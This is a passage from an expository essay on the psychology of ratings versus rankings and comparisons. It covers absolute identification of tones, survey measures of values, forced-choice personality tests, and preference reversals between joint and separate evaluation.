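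Ratings also depend on the mix of items. Petrov and Anderson ran some blocks of trials with mostly long distances and others with mostly short ones. With feedback, students gave the same distance a slightly higher number in the blocks with mostly long distances. In a second experiment, without feedback, people gave the same distance a lower rating when most of the others were long.

The errors in successive ratings are therefore not independent. If every rater sees the items in the same order, the item that follows the worst one is likely to get too low a score from all of them, and averaging more raters won't correct it. Giving each rater a separate random order turns this shared error into noise that averages out. Comparisons need the same precaution, because researchers have also found assimilation in judgments of relative loudness.

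### Judging each item against the last

Stewart and colleagues propose that people asked for an absolute judgment make a relative one. In their relative judgment model, a listener has no usable long-term memory of what each numbered tone sounds like. The listener judges how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that difference to the last tone's correct number.

The perceived difference between the current tone and the previous one is

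D = A ln(X_now / X_before)

where X is the frequency and A is a constant for the sense involved. The logarithm is there because equal ratios of frequency sound like equal steps. The answer is then

R = F + (D + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂ + …) / λ + ρZ

F is the correct number for the previous tone, and λ converts a heard difference into steps on the scale. D₁ is the difference between the previous tone and the one before it, D₂ is the difference before that, and so on. Memory of these earlier differences distorts the new one, with weights α that are smaller for older differences. Z is random noise from turning a difference into a number, and ρ is the number of answers still possible once the listener has heard whether the new tone is higher or lower.

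Suppose a listener hears tones 3, 8 and 5. In the model's best fit to one of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, α₁ is about 0.11 and λ is close to 1. If we ignore older differences and noise, the model's answer to the third tone is 8 + (5 − 8) + 0.11 × (8 − 3), or about 5.55. The leftover difference between the first two tones has moved the answer from 5 towards the 8 just before it, which is assimilation, and away from the 3 before that, which is contrast.

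The noise term explains why spacing hardly matters. It is measured in steps on the answer scale, so spreading the tones out in hertz doesn't change it. In the example, seven answers lie below 8, and the fitted noise has a standard deviation of about 1.5 steps. If a tone repeats, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is only 0.2. This fits the data. With ten tones, listeners named an immediately repeated tone correctly more than 98% of the time, and they put the new tone on the wrong side of the previous one in only 1.2% of answers. Listeners easily hear the direction of a change, and most of their errors come from turning its size into a number.

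To test the relative model, Stewart and colleagues gave 19 students false feedback on 5% of trials, such as showing 4 when the true number was 3. The model predicts that the next answer will be one step too high. People with a fixed memory of each tone should ignore the false number, or perhaps shift their whole scale when they think they have made a mistake. So the researchers also looked at trials where a student had answered 4 by mistake and the feedback wrongly confirmed it. Those students had no reason to shift their scale, but their next answers moved as well. The average shift across both kinds of trial was 0.57 of a step. Purely relative judgment would have produced a full step, so the students seem to have remembered something besides the last tone.

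An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the same conclusion. People identified sounds at eight loudness levels, and each sound was randomly either a tone or a hiss. When a hiss followed a tone or a tone followed a hiss, the previous sound influenced the answer less, and people became less accurate. They should have become more accurate if that influence were just a bias in an otherwise absolute judgment.

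The model also predicts that ratings will be less accurate without feedback, because a person has only their own last answer to build on and each error carries over into the next judgment. When Stewart and colleagues simulated this with ten tones, the information in the answers fell from 1.23 bits to 0.73, less than the one bit needed to sort tones reliably into high and low.

### Reference points in memory

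Rival models store absolute reference points. In Petrov and Anderson's model, ANCHOR, each number on the scale has an "anchor", a remembered typical magnitude. A new stimulus produces a noisy impression M, and each anchor i gets a score

G_i = −|M − A_i| + H·B_i

where A_i is a noisy recollection of the anchor's magnitude and B_i is higher for numbers used often or recently. H sets how much that history counts. An anchor with a higher score is more likely to come to mind, though the best one doesn't always win. The person then compares the stimulus with that anchor, may adjust the number up or down, and finally updates the anchors. Because a recently used number comes to mind more easily, the model produces assimilation without making the previous item the yardstick. ANCHOR transmitted 1.57 bits in simulations, against the students' 1.68. Stewart and colleagues object that it predicts assimilation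 to items two or more trials back, where experiments with feedback find contrast.

The students' own accounts fit a mixture of the two theories. Of the 19 who described their method, six said they used the previous distance as a reference, five mentioned stable images of 1 and 9, and four mentioned the midpoint. People may be wrong about how they reach a judgment, but there is also other evidence for longer memory. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's answers were biased towards the previous day's numbering.

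Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accepted that the relative model predicts most patterns in people's choices but pointed out that it does not predict how long they take. They had also found that accuracy rises after a large jump between items, and argued that the model could match this only by getting other effects wrong. In reply, Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, fitted the model to trial-by-trial data and found that it does predict a rise, but one that is too small. Brown, Marley and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Model of Choices and Response Times in Absolute Identification*, combined memory for recent items with memory for the whole set in a model called SAMBA, which covers both choices and response times. Two later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (2016) provide further evidence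 against a purely relative account. People most likely use a mixture of judging against the last item and judging against fixed anchors, since neither explains the half-step shift after false feedback very well.

The capacity limit is also less rigid than Miller thought. Most early studies found that practice hardly helped, but in a 2004 experiment three people became much better at identifying line lengths. In *Increasing Capacity*, Dodds, Donkin and Brown (2011) tested many more people on lines and other stimuli. After about ten hours of practice over ten days, 22 of 58 participants could identify more than nine stimuli, and the best reached the equivalent of 17.5 out of a possible 36. They were given correct answers during practice, which raters of poems don't have. A scoring guide with a sample essay for each grade might partly serve the same purpose by giving examiners reference points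 they can look at again.

### From tones to essays

The experiments on tones and lengths support the usual argument that judges making comparisons do not have to remember an absolute scale, at least for simple stimuli. Essays and chatbot answers differ from tones in several ways, and most of these differences weaken the argument.

Miller restricted his limit to stimuli that vary in one respect, since people recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Each extra attribute adds information, though less than it would alone. Listeners who judged pitch and loudness together transmitted 3.1 bits, while the separate results for pitch and loudness added up to 4.8. In the most complex experiment he described, tones varied in six ways, with five values of each, and listeners rated every attribute separately. They transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 kinds of tone, but only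 1.2 bits per attribute. Separate scores for an answer's helpfulness, humor and other qualities may therefore carry more information than one overall score, even if each is cruder. To give an overall score, a judge must also combine those qualities into one number, which Miller's listeners did not have to do.

The relative model is also harder to apply to essays. With evenly spaced tones, a listener needs to know only how big one step is. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, accept that unevenly spaced stimuli require long-term knowledge of how the categories are laid out, and essays are not evenly spaced in quality. Stewart and colleagues' listeners also judged 840 tones in about 45 minutes, whereas an examiner may spend minutes on each essay. Experiments with essays are needed to test whether the previous essay affects a grade as strongly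 as the previous tone affects the number a listener gives.

Comparisons may lose some of their advantage when the items are long answers, because comparing them depends on memory. The same is true of tones. Memory for a tone's pitch fades quickly during silence, and faster still if a similar tone comes in between, so the two tones need to be close together in time. A judge can take in two circles at a glance but has to read long answers one after the other.

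The most important difference between judging circles or tones and judging taglines is how noisy the judge's impressions are. Suppose one item is better by 1 point, each impression has a standard deviation of 0.4, and turning an impression into a number adds separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. A direct choice is right 96% of the time, while separate scores put the items in the right order 79% of the time. If the standard deviation of the impressions rises to 3, to represent items as hard to judge as taglines, and nothing else changes, both formats are right 59% of the time. A comparison avoids the noise of assigning numbers, which causes most of the errors for circles and tones, but it can't remove a judge's uncertainty about which tagline is better.

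## Rating and ranking personal values in surveys

Answers about personal values can't be marked right or wrong, as judgments of tones or circles can, and most people think that nearly all the values on a typical list are good. In the 1960s the psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up two lists of 18 values each and asked people to rank each list by importance. One list has "terminal" values, or goals in life, such as freedom, and the other has "instrumental" values, or ways of behaving, such as being honest. Ranking suited Rokeach's theory because he defined a value as a belief that one way of living is preferable to its opposite.

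The sociologist Melvin Kohn used a shorter procedure for the qualities parents want in a child. Parents read a card with 13 qualities, including honesty, good manners, obedience and an interest in how and why things happen. They picked the three most desirable and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. This sorts the qualities into five levels, which hold 1, 2, 7, 2 and 1 qualities. A ranking is a set of comparisons made together, so a full ranking of 13 items orders all 78 pairs. Kohn's procedure orders 55 of them and leaves 23 tied.

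Many researchers now have people rate each value separately instead of ranking them. The Human Values Scale, which the German research institute GESIS documents, has six answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Rating is quicker than ranking a long list, and three times as quick according to one 1979 estimate.

### The 1980 experiment on parents' values

Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared the two formats using face-to-face interviews with 1,468 people from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. A random third rated Kohn's 13 qualities from "not at all important" to "extremely important", and the rest used Kohn's ranking procedure. An earlier draft of the article, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives results for the parents in the sample, of whom 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them.

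The average order hardly depended on the format. The correlation between the two orders was 0.97, with honesty first in both and "acts like a boy (or girl) should" last. But the ratings were much closer together:

| Quality | Ranked in the top three | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 66% | 66% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 41% | 40% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
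| Good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts like a boy (or girl) should | 3% | 25% |

The average parent called 4.4 qualities extremely important, whereas ranking allowed exactly three in the top group.

Ratings and rankings gave different results about which values go together. Kohn had found that parents differ along one dimension, from self-direction (good judgment, curiosity) to conformity (obedience, good manners), and that middle-class parents lean towards self-direction. The draft tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. A single factor running from self-direction to conformity fit the rankings, though only marginally. The ratings needed two factors, which had a correlation of +0.68. Someone with only the rankings would conclude that parents trade obedience against independence, whereas the ratings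 suggest that parents who want one usually want the other too.

In the draft, the parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted where they stood between self-direction and conformity better with rankings than with ratings. These characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the factor from the rankings and 27% in the equivalent measure from the ratings.

### Giving every value the same high rating

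When a parent rates all 13 qualities "extremely important", the ratings don't show which matters most to that parent. Survey researchers call this non-differentiation. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, attribute it to people settling for an acceptable answer when the best answer would take too much effort. Of the 468 people who rated the qualities, 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and 42% gave the same rating to at least nine. People with less education differentiated less. The variance of a person's ratings averaged 0.32 among those who had not finished high school and 0.63 among college graduates. Parents, who had presumably thought more about the subject, did not differentiate more than people without children.

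These people could explain why the ratings gave different correlations. Someone who rates everything high adds a positive correlation between every pair of qualities, whatever the qualities are. Krosnick and Alwin therefore fitted a model with a third factor for a general tendency to rate high, then removed the people who differentiated least, step by step:

| People left in the analysis | Correlation of self-direction and conformity | Strength of education's link with self-direction |
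|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Without those who rated all 13 the same | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Without those who rated 11 or more the same | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Without those who rated 9 or more the same | −0.43 | 0.31 |
| Without those who rated 8 or more the same | −0.47 | 0.35 |

The link between education and conformity stayed close to 0.5 throughout. In the published version of this test, *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) concluded that the remaining people's ratings resemble rankings and that ranking may be the better method.

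The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The largest change in the correlation, from +0.68 among parents in the draft to −0.12 among all raters, came from adding the third factor to the statistical model. The correlation stayed at −0.12 when Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who gave 13 identical ratings, the clearest cases of non-differentiation. It changed only when they also removed people who had made some distinctions.

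Some of that movement would happen even if every answer were sincere. Suppose each person has an average score for self-direction and another for conformity, and the two scores are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.12. Removing the 42% of people whose two scores are closest together changes the correlation to about −0.36, because the people who remain favour one value over the other. Krosnick and Alwin checked for a related problem and found that the variances of the two value factors did not change as people were removed from the sample. In this calculation the variances would grow by more than a third, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the possibility of selection is still a reason to doubt that the remaining answers match what everyone would have answered with more effort.

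Equal ratings can also be honest. A parent may think that honesty, judgment and consideration are all extremely important, and a judge may think that three good poems all deserve a 5. Ranking would make them put the items in order, but that order may mean very little.

### Ranks that always add up to the same total

Rankings have a constraint of their own. Suppose Ana and Ben rate four values from 1 to 10:

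| | Honesty | Judgment | Obedience | Neatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben's ratings | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranks for both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Ana cares strongly about all four and Ben cares little about any, but their rankings are identical. Everyone's ranks add up to 10, so rankings can't show that one person cares more than another overall. Psychologists call such data ipsative. Researchers often subtract each person's average from their ratings to correct for a habit of scoring high or low, but this also removes any overall difference between people. Ana's and Ben's ratings both become 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

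A fixed total also forces some correlations to be negative. If the ranks of k items each have variance σ² and their average correlation is r̄, the variance of the total is

kσ² + k(k − 1)r̄σ² = 0, so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

The variance of the total is zero because every respondent's ranks add up to the same number. With four values, the average correlation between their ranks has to be −1/3, even in a population where people who care about one value care about all of them. With Kohn's 13 qualities it is −1/12, and with one of Rokeach's 18-value lists it is −1/17.

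The negative correlations that ranking produces can become stronger when a researcher adds items together. In the four-value example, the four ranks always add up to 10, so the sum for honesty and judgment has a correlation of exactly −1 with the sum for obedience and neatness. In the 1980 ratings, five of Kohn's qualities clustered as self-direction and three as conformity. If people filled in Kohn's ranking at random, their total scores for these two clusters would have a correlation of −√(15/80), or −0.43. A negative correlation of that size in rankings is therefore no evidence that parents see self-direction and conformity as opposed.

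The draft of Alwin and Krosnick's article used a factor model that allows for the fixed total of the ranks. The model can't recover whether a parent who puts curiosity first dislikes obedience or likes it almost as much, because rankings don't record this. Many researchers have applied ordinary factor analysis to rankings without allowing for the fixed total. Hino and Imai (2008), who compared the two formats on a well-known scale of political values in *Ranking vs. Rating*, write that the danger of doing this is often neglected.

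The constraint does not explain why the rankings were more strongly linked to education and the other background characteristics, since random rankings would not be linked to them at all. By that test, the rankings carried more information about where a parent stood between self-direction and conformity. But this test favors rankings, because that position is itself a relative judgment.

### Answers repeated after two months

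Early studies of Rokeach's lists found that individual answers were not very stable. Hollen concluded in a thesis that the ranking scales were reliable enough to tell groups apart, but not to correlate one person's values with other traits. Around 1980, three studies, including one by William Rankin and Joel Grube, retested people using both ratings and rankings. According to the review in *The Measurement of Values for Children*, rankings were more stable over time, but the differences were generally small.

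In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger test with 5,492 members of a Dutch internet panel. The items were 17 aspects of a job, such as good pay, interesting work and pleasant colleagues. People either rated each one from 1 to 5 or ranked them by picking the three most important and the least important. They answered again at least two months later. About 1,700 ranked both times, about the same number rated both times, and about 1,000 switched in each direction. Most earlier studies had given the two formats to different people. The few that gave both to the same people usually did so in one questionnaire, where the first answer can influence the second.

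The researchers used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar preferences. Both formats produced an "intrinsic" group, which cares most about the work itself, and an "extrinsic" group, which cares most about things like pay, hours and security. The rankings also produced a group with social values. The ratings also produced a group focused on people at work and a group that rated all the items nearly the same.

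An estimated 86% of those who ranked twice were in the same group both times, compared with 63% of those who rated twice. Chance agreement is lower with four groups than with three, but after correcting for this, group membership is still clearly more stable with rankings, with a kappa of 0.79 compared with 0.49 for ratings.

The gap comes from people who were outside the intrinsic and extrinsic groups on at least one occasion. Among people who were in one of these two groups on both occasions, 8% of those who ranked twice switched from one to the other, compared with 3% of those who rated twice. Among those who ranked once and rated once, 8% switched, whichever format came first. Changing from ranking to rating caused no more switches between the two groups than asking for the ranking again. This comparison leaves out more than half of the people who rated at least once, because so many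 of them fell into the other two groups when they rated.

Of the non-differentiators who rated first and ranked later, 29% ended up in the intrinsic group, 45% in the extrinsic group and 27% in the social group, compared with 31%, 44% and 25% of everyone who did the two tasks in that order. Forcing non-differentiators to rank did not distort the overall picture, though this doesn't prove that they had thought about their choices. Non-differentiation was also not a fixed habit, since only 45% of those who showed it in their first ratings did so again in their second.

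When people ranked job aspects, they were more likely to choose those near the top of the list, but list order had no such effect on ratings. Good pay also came out much higher in rankings than in ratings, even after the model adjusted for list order. Moors and colleagues suggest that people are happy to put pay in their top three but reluctant to rate it above everything else because that might look greedy.

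### Which format predicts attitudes and behaviour

Stable answers are useful only if they measure something. Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same people rank and rate 42 values, then give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judge how acceptable 74 kinds of behaviour were. Before looking at the results, they chose 18 value-attitude pairs they expected to be related. They also expected people who valued honesty to disapprove of 18 dishonest acts, which brought the total to 36 correlations.

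Ratings predicted better than rankings overall. The researchers also split people into thirds by how many values they had rated differently. Ratings tended to do better in the low and middle thirds, the opposite of what one would expect if people gave equal ratings mostly out of laziness. A likely reason is that a person who values honesty as much as nine other things may rank it tenth, even though they disapprove of lying as strongly as someone who ranks it first. A rating records how strongly the person values honesty, which is what matters for predicting how they judge a lie. The difference between how much a parent values obedience and curiosity matters more for predicting whether they would choose an obedient child over a curious one.

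Some people give higher ratings overall than others, which can also create false correlations. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere had 202 Australians rate values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who groups values into ten types. Another 404 people picked the most and least important from small sets of the same types (best–worst scaling). Everyone also reported how often they did 20 things, two for each type of value. Of the 200 possible correlations between values and behaviours, 111 were statistically significant for the raw ratings, but 86 of those were with behaviours that belonged to a different value. People who rated values high also tended to report doing everything often. When the researchers controlled for each person's average ratings of values and behaviours, only 20 of the mismatched correlations remained, compared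 with 28 for best–worst choices.

Maio and colleagues' honesty test is partly protected against this problem, because people who value honesty should give dishonest acts low scores for acceptability. A habit of giving high scores would weaken that negative correlation.

### Choosing first, then rating

Rankings separate values that people would rate the same, and ratings show how much people care about each value. Researchers have tried to get both by having people compare the values before rating them. In two experiments with mail surveys of the general public, people picked their most and least important values from a list and then rated the whole list. Their ratings were more spread out than those of people who only rated, with fewer bunched at the top, and had stronger relationships with other variables. The result held for different lists of values and different numbers of rating points.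 Ranking the full list before rating it, which is more demanding, increased differentiation among college students but not among their parents.

Choosing values before rating them doesn't always spread the ratings much. In Schwartz's survey, people pick their most important value and the one they most oppose, then rate the rest on a nine-point scale from −1 to 7. In Lee and colleagues' sample, eight of the ten value types had averages above the midpoint, and four of those had the same average, 4.36.

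A more recent alternative is to have respondents compare values in pairs. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) reports an exploratory survey experiment on values related to liberal democracy. Comparisons took longer than ratings with the same wording, but they were more reliable and had higher construct validity, meaning that their relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts. Long lists produce many pairs (153 for one of Rokeach's lists), so the method includes a plan for leaving some out.

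### Forced-choice personality tests

Employers have another reason to avoid ratings, which is that a job applicant can agree with every flattering statement on a personality test. Some tests therefore present statements in small blocks and ask which is most like the applicant. One block might contain "I finish what I start" and "I cheer people up". Traditional scoring adds a point for conscientiousness if the applicant picks the first, or for extraversion if they pick the second. Every applicant then gets the same total, as with ranks, so someone who is not very conscientious can still score high on conscientiousness by being even less extraverted.

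In 2011 the psychometricians Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares proposed a way round this, based on Thurstone's model of choice. Each statement i has an appeal for each person:

t_i = μ_i + λ_i η_a + ε_i

Here η_a is the person's level of the trait a that the statement reflects, μ_i is the statement's average appeal, λ_i is how strongly the trait affects that appeal, and ε_i is random error with variance ψ_i². The person picks whichever statement has more appeal at that moment, so for statements i and j, which reflect traits a and b,

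P(i over j) = Φ( (μ_i − μ_j + λ_i η_a − λ_j η_b) / √(ψ_i² + ψ_j²) )

Researchers estimate μ, λ and ψ from many people's choices and then work out the trait levels that best explain each person's answers.

This can recover a person's overall level, but only if the values of λ differ. For example, one applicant might have trait levels of 2 for conscientiousness and 1 for extraversion, and another might have 0 and −1. The statements in this example are equally appealing on average, and each has an error variance of 1. If λ is 1 for both statements in the example block, only the difference between the traits affects the choice. That difference is 1 for both applicants, so each chooses "I finish what I start" with a probability of 76%. Replacing that statement with "I often leave things unfinished", for which λ is −1, makes the choice depend on the sum of the traits. The sum is 3 for the first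 applicant and −1 for the second, so they choose "I cheer people up" with probabilities of 98% and 24%. The difference from the first block and the sum from the second are enough to determine both trait levels.

The recovered levels are relative to other people, because the model sets the population average for each trait at zero. An employer can use them to tell whether one applicant is more conscientious than another, but not whether either is conscientious enough for the job. Comparisons of the goldfish poems have the same limitation, and *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) presents three methods for addressing it.

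The second block also weakens the protection against faking, because any applicant can see that "I often leave things unfinished" is the wrong answer. A test made only of flattering statements must rely on smaller differences in λ. If λ is 1 for one statement and 0.8 for the other, raising both traits by one point changes the difference in appeal by only 0.2, so the test needs many more blocks to measure a person's overall level.

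## Reversals between options judged together and options judged alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and say how much they would pay. One dictionary had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, and the other had 10,000 entries and looked new. Students who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller. Students who saw only one offered an average of $20 if it was the larger and $24 if it was the smaller.

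Psychologists call these two situations joint and separate evaluation. The noise of turning impressions into numbers explains most of the errors with tones and circles, but it can't easily explain this result, because noise can make an order less clear but doesn't reverse it. With only 116 students, the $4 gap in separate evaluation could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change between the two situations is far too large for that.

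### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows a torn cover is bad. A student who sees one dictionary therefore relies mostly on the cover, while a student who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries. According to this "evaluability hypothesis", an attribute that is hard to judge alone gains weight when a second option supplies a reference point. The hypothesis also predicts that, in any reversal, the option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute does better in joint evaluation.

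Hsee tested this prediction by having students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in a language called KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate could tell how good the grades were but had little idea how much experience 10 or 70 programs represented. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that these students offered the experienced programmer $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced programmer $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200.

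Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Hsee eliminated a reversal. Students priced two CD players, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was measured by total harmonic distortion, which was 0.003% for the first player and 0.01% for the second. All the students knew that lower was better, but only half learned that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
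|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, judged together | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, judged alone | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, judged together | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, judged alone | $222 | $177 |

Once students knew the range, they favored the player with better sound whether they judged the players together or separately. Instructions can therefore provide a reference point, just as a second option can.

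Hsee and colleagues also had 294 students rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Among students who knew nothing about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Among those who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. A third group, who knew only that the average score was 1,250, gave similar ratings to 1,100 and 1,200, and similar but higher ratings to 1,300 and 1,400. Sample essays in a scoring guide might bring ratings closer to comparisons in the same way.

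### A reversal with no random error

Suppose every judge gives each dictionary a score out of 10 for size and another for condition. The larger one gets 8 for size and 3 for condition, and the smaller one gets 4 and 8. The judge then combines the two scores:

value = w × size + (1 − w) × condition

The only thing that changes between the two situations is w, the weight on size:

| | Weight on size | Larger, torn | Smaller, like new |
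|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 0.2 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Judged together | 0.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

The order flips when w passes 5/9. Within each format, the judges all agree and would give the same answer again, so the usual measures of agreement would all be perfect. Yet the two formats produce opposite winners every time, so high reliability in both is no evidence that they measure the same preference.

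### When less is worth more

Each dictionary was better than the other in one respect. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, showed that people can pay more for an option that is worse overall, as long as they don't see the better one:

| | Judged alone | Judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 40-piece dinner set, 9 pieces broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
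| 24-piece dinner set, none broken | $32.69 | $29.70 |

The larger dinner set contained everything in the smaller one, plus six good cups and a good saucer. People who saw only one set could easily tell whether it was complete but probably had little idea how much 24 or 31 good pieces were worth.

In another experiment, students imagined receiving a gift from a friend. Some received a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, and others received a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. The students with the scarf rated their friend as more generous, with an average of 5.63 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.00 for the coat. Hsee attributes this to people judging a gift against others of its kind. If raters judge poems the same way, they could score an excellent limerick higher than a mediocre sonnet but still pick the sonnet in a direct choice.

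The results for separate evaluation have replicated well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the gift experiment with 7,646 people, whose ratings averaged 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat. The difference was 0.78 standard deviations, slightly larger than the original 0.69. But the replication didn't include joint evaluation, so it doesn't test the reversal.

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated all three experiments with 403 people. People who judged one option alone again put a higher value on the scarf, the overfilled cup and the smaller dinner set. The results were weaker when people judged both options together. They still offered more for the larger serving of ice cream (effect size 0.33), but the effect for the larger dinner set was only 0.09, too small to distinguish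 from zero. A SIPS conference talk on the replication, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), raises the possibility that Hsee's explanation is wrong.

The dinner sets are still evidence that judging options together or alone matters. People who saw only one set clearly valued the smaller one more highly, by 0.76 standard deviations, while people who saw both had no clear preference. Counting only reversals would miss this large change in judgment, because the order didn't clearly reverse.

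### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People in Hsee's experiments named a price whether they saw one option or two. Switching from ratings to comparisons usually changes the type of answer as well, and psychologists knew long before 1996 that this could reverse preferences too. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had 261 male students choose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) give an example of a pair:

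- a 97% chance to win $4, otherwise lose $1
- a 31% chance to win $16, otherwise lose $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.90 on average, but students who chose the safer bet in such pairs often bid more for the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who bid start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them.

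These reversals can be stable. Lichtenstein and Slovic describe a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times he saw the pair. He also bid on each bet three times, and he always bid more for the long shot (500, 650 and 550 points) than for the safer bet (400 points each time). In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they found the same kind of reversal among customers in a Las Vegas casino.

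Bids and ratings can also disagree. *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, on Read the Sequences, describes an experiment by Slovic and co-authors on two bets. People priced a 29/36 chance to win $2 at an average of $1.25 and a 7/36 chance to win $9 at $2.11, but they rated the first bet as much more attractive, at 13.2 against 7.5. The ratings favoured the more likely win, as choices often do. People found the second bet more attractive when they would also lose 5 cents if they didn't win the $9. This version had an average rating of 14.9, compared with 9.4 for the original bet in the same experiment, presumably because $9 looks large next to 5 cents.

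Ratings and choices can disagree even when people see all the options together. In a 1997 experiment by Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson, which Hsee and colleagues review, people saw several products side by side. Those who chose one tended to favour cheaper brands, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive brands, such as a $179 Panasonic.

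### The prominence effect

In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described another reversal between two tasks in which people see both options. Hsee and colleagues give an example with two candidates for an engineering job:

| | Technical score | Human relations score |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86 | 76 |
| Candidate B | 78 | 91 |

Most people chose A. Others did a matching task, where they filled in one missing score out of the four to make the candidates equally good. Their numbers usually implied that B was better. For example, someone who thinks a technical score of 76 would make B as good as A should prefer B, whose actual technical score is 78.

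People can give both answers if they weight the two scores differently in each task. A comes out ahead only if technical skill gets more than about 65% (15/23) of the weight. A person who gives it 60% would fill in 76. Tversky and his co-authors proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. To choose, people only need a reason to favour one candidate, and being better at the main part of the job is a good reason. Matching requires them to work out how many points of one score are worth a point of the other.

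The prominence effect gives another reason to expect ratings and comparisons to differ. A judge may choose between two essays on the quality of the argument alone, but may also give credit for spelling and style when scoring them. Prominence doesn't explain Hsee's reversals, though, since telling students the range of distortion for CD players made one reversal disappear without making sound quality any more important to them.

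### Inconsistent preferences or a distorted answer

A person who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other might have no consistent order of preference. They could, for example, prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4.25 in cash, and the cash to the safe bet. Such preferences are intransitive, and no set of scores can represent them. Or the person may have a consistent order, but either the choice or the prices distort it.

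Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by adding a sure amount of cash. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The researchers then have the person choose between each bet and a sum between those two prices, such as $4.25:

| Choices against $4.25 | Explanation |
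|---|---|
| Takes the long shot, but takes the cash over the safe bet | Intransitive preferences |
| Takes the cash over both bets | Price for the long shot too high |
| Takes both bets over the cash | Price for the safe bet too low |
| Takes the safe bet, but takes the cash over the long shot | Both prices wrong |

Only about a tenth of the reversals were intransitive. About two thirds occurred solely because people priced the long shot too high.

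Most people's choices were therefore consistent with one another, but their prices conflicted with those choices. This doesn't prove that the choices were right, because the test used them as the standard for judging whether a price was too high. It also doesn't count against all ratings, since attractiveness ratings of single bets favoured the bet more likely to win.

Seeing one gamble at a time may also have contributed to the original reversals. In the experiments reported in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated gambles separately preferred the riskier ones whether they were choosing or pricing.

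### Which judgment to trust

For the ice cream and dinner sets, joint evaluation seems better because it lets people see which option contains more. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that turned out well and one that turned out badly. The way they made the two decisions differed most in whether they had considered alternatives. This is weaker evidence, because people who regret a decision may be more likely to remember it as careless.

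But Hsee doesn't think joint evaluation is always better, because people often choose between several options and then live with only one. He and his co-authors give the example of an ugly loudspeaker that sounds slightly better than an attractive one. In the shop, a customer can hear the difference and may buy the ugly one. At home, with nothing to compare it to, the customer no longer notices the better sound but still sees how ugly the speaker is. Hsee and Zhang (2004) suggest that people may similarly choose a tedious job that pays $70,000 over an interesting one that pays $60,000, even if the second would make them happier.

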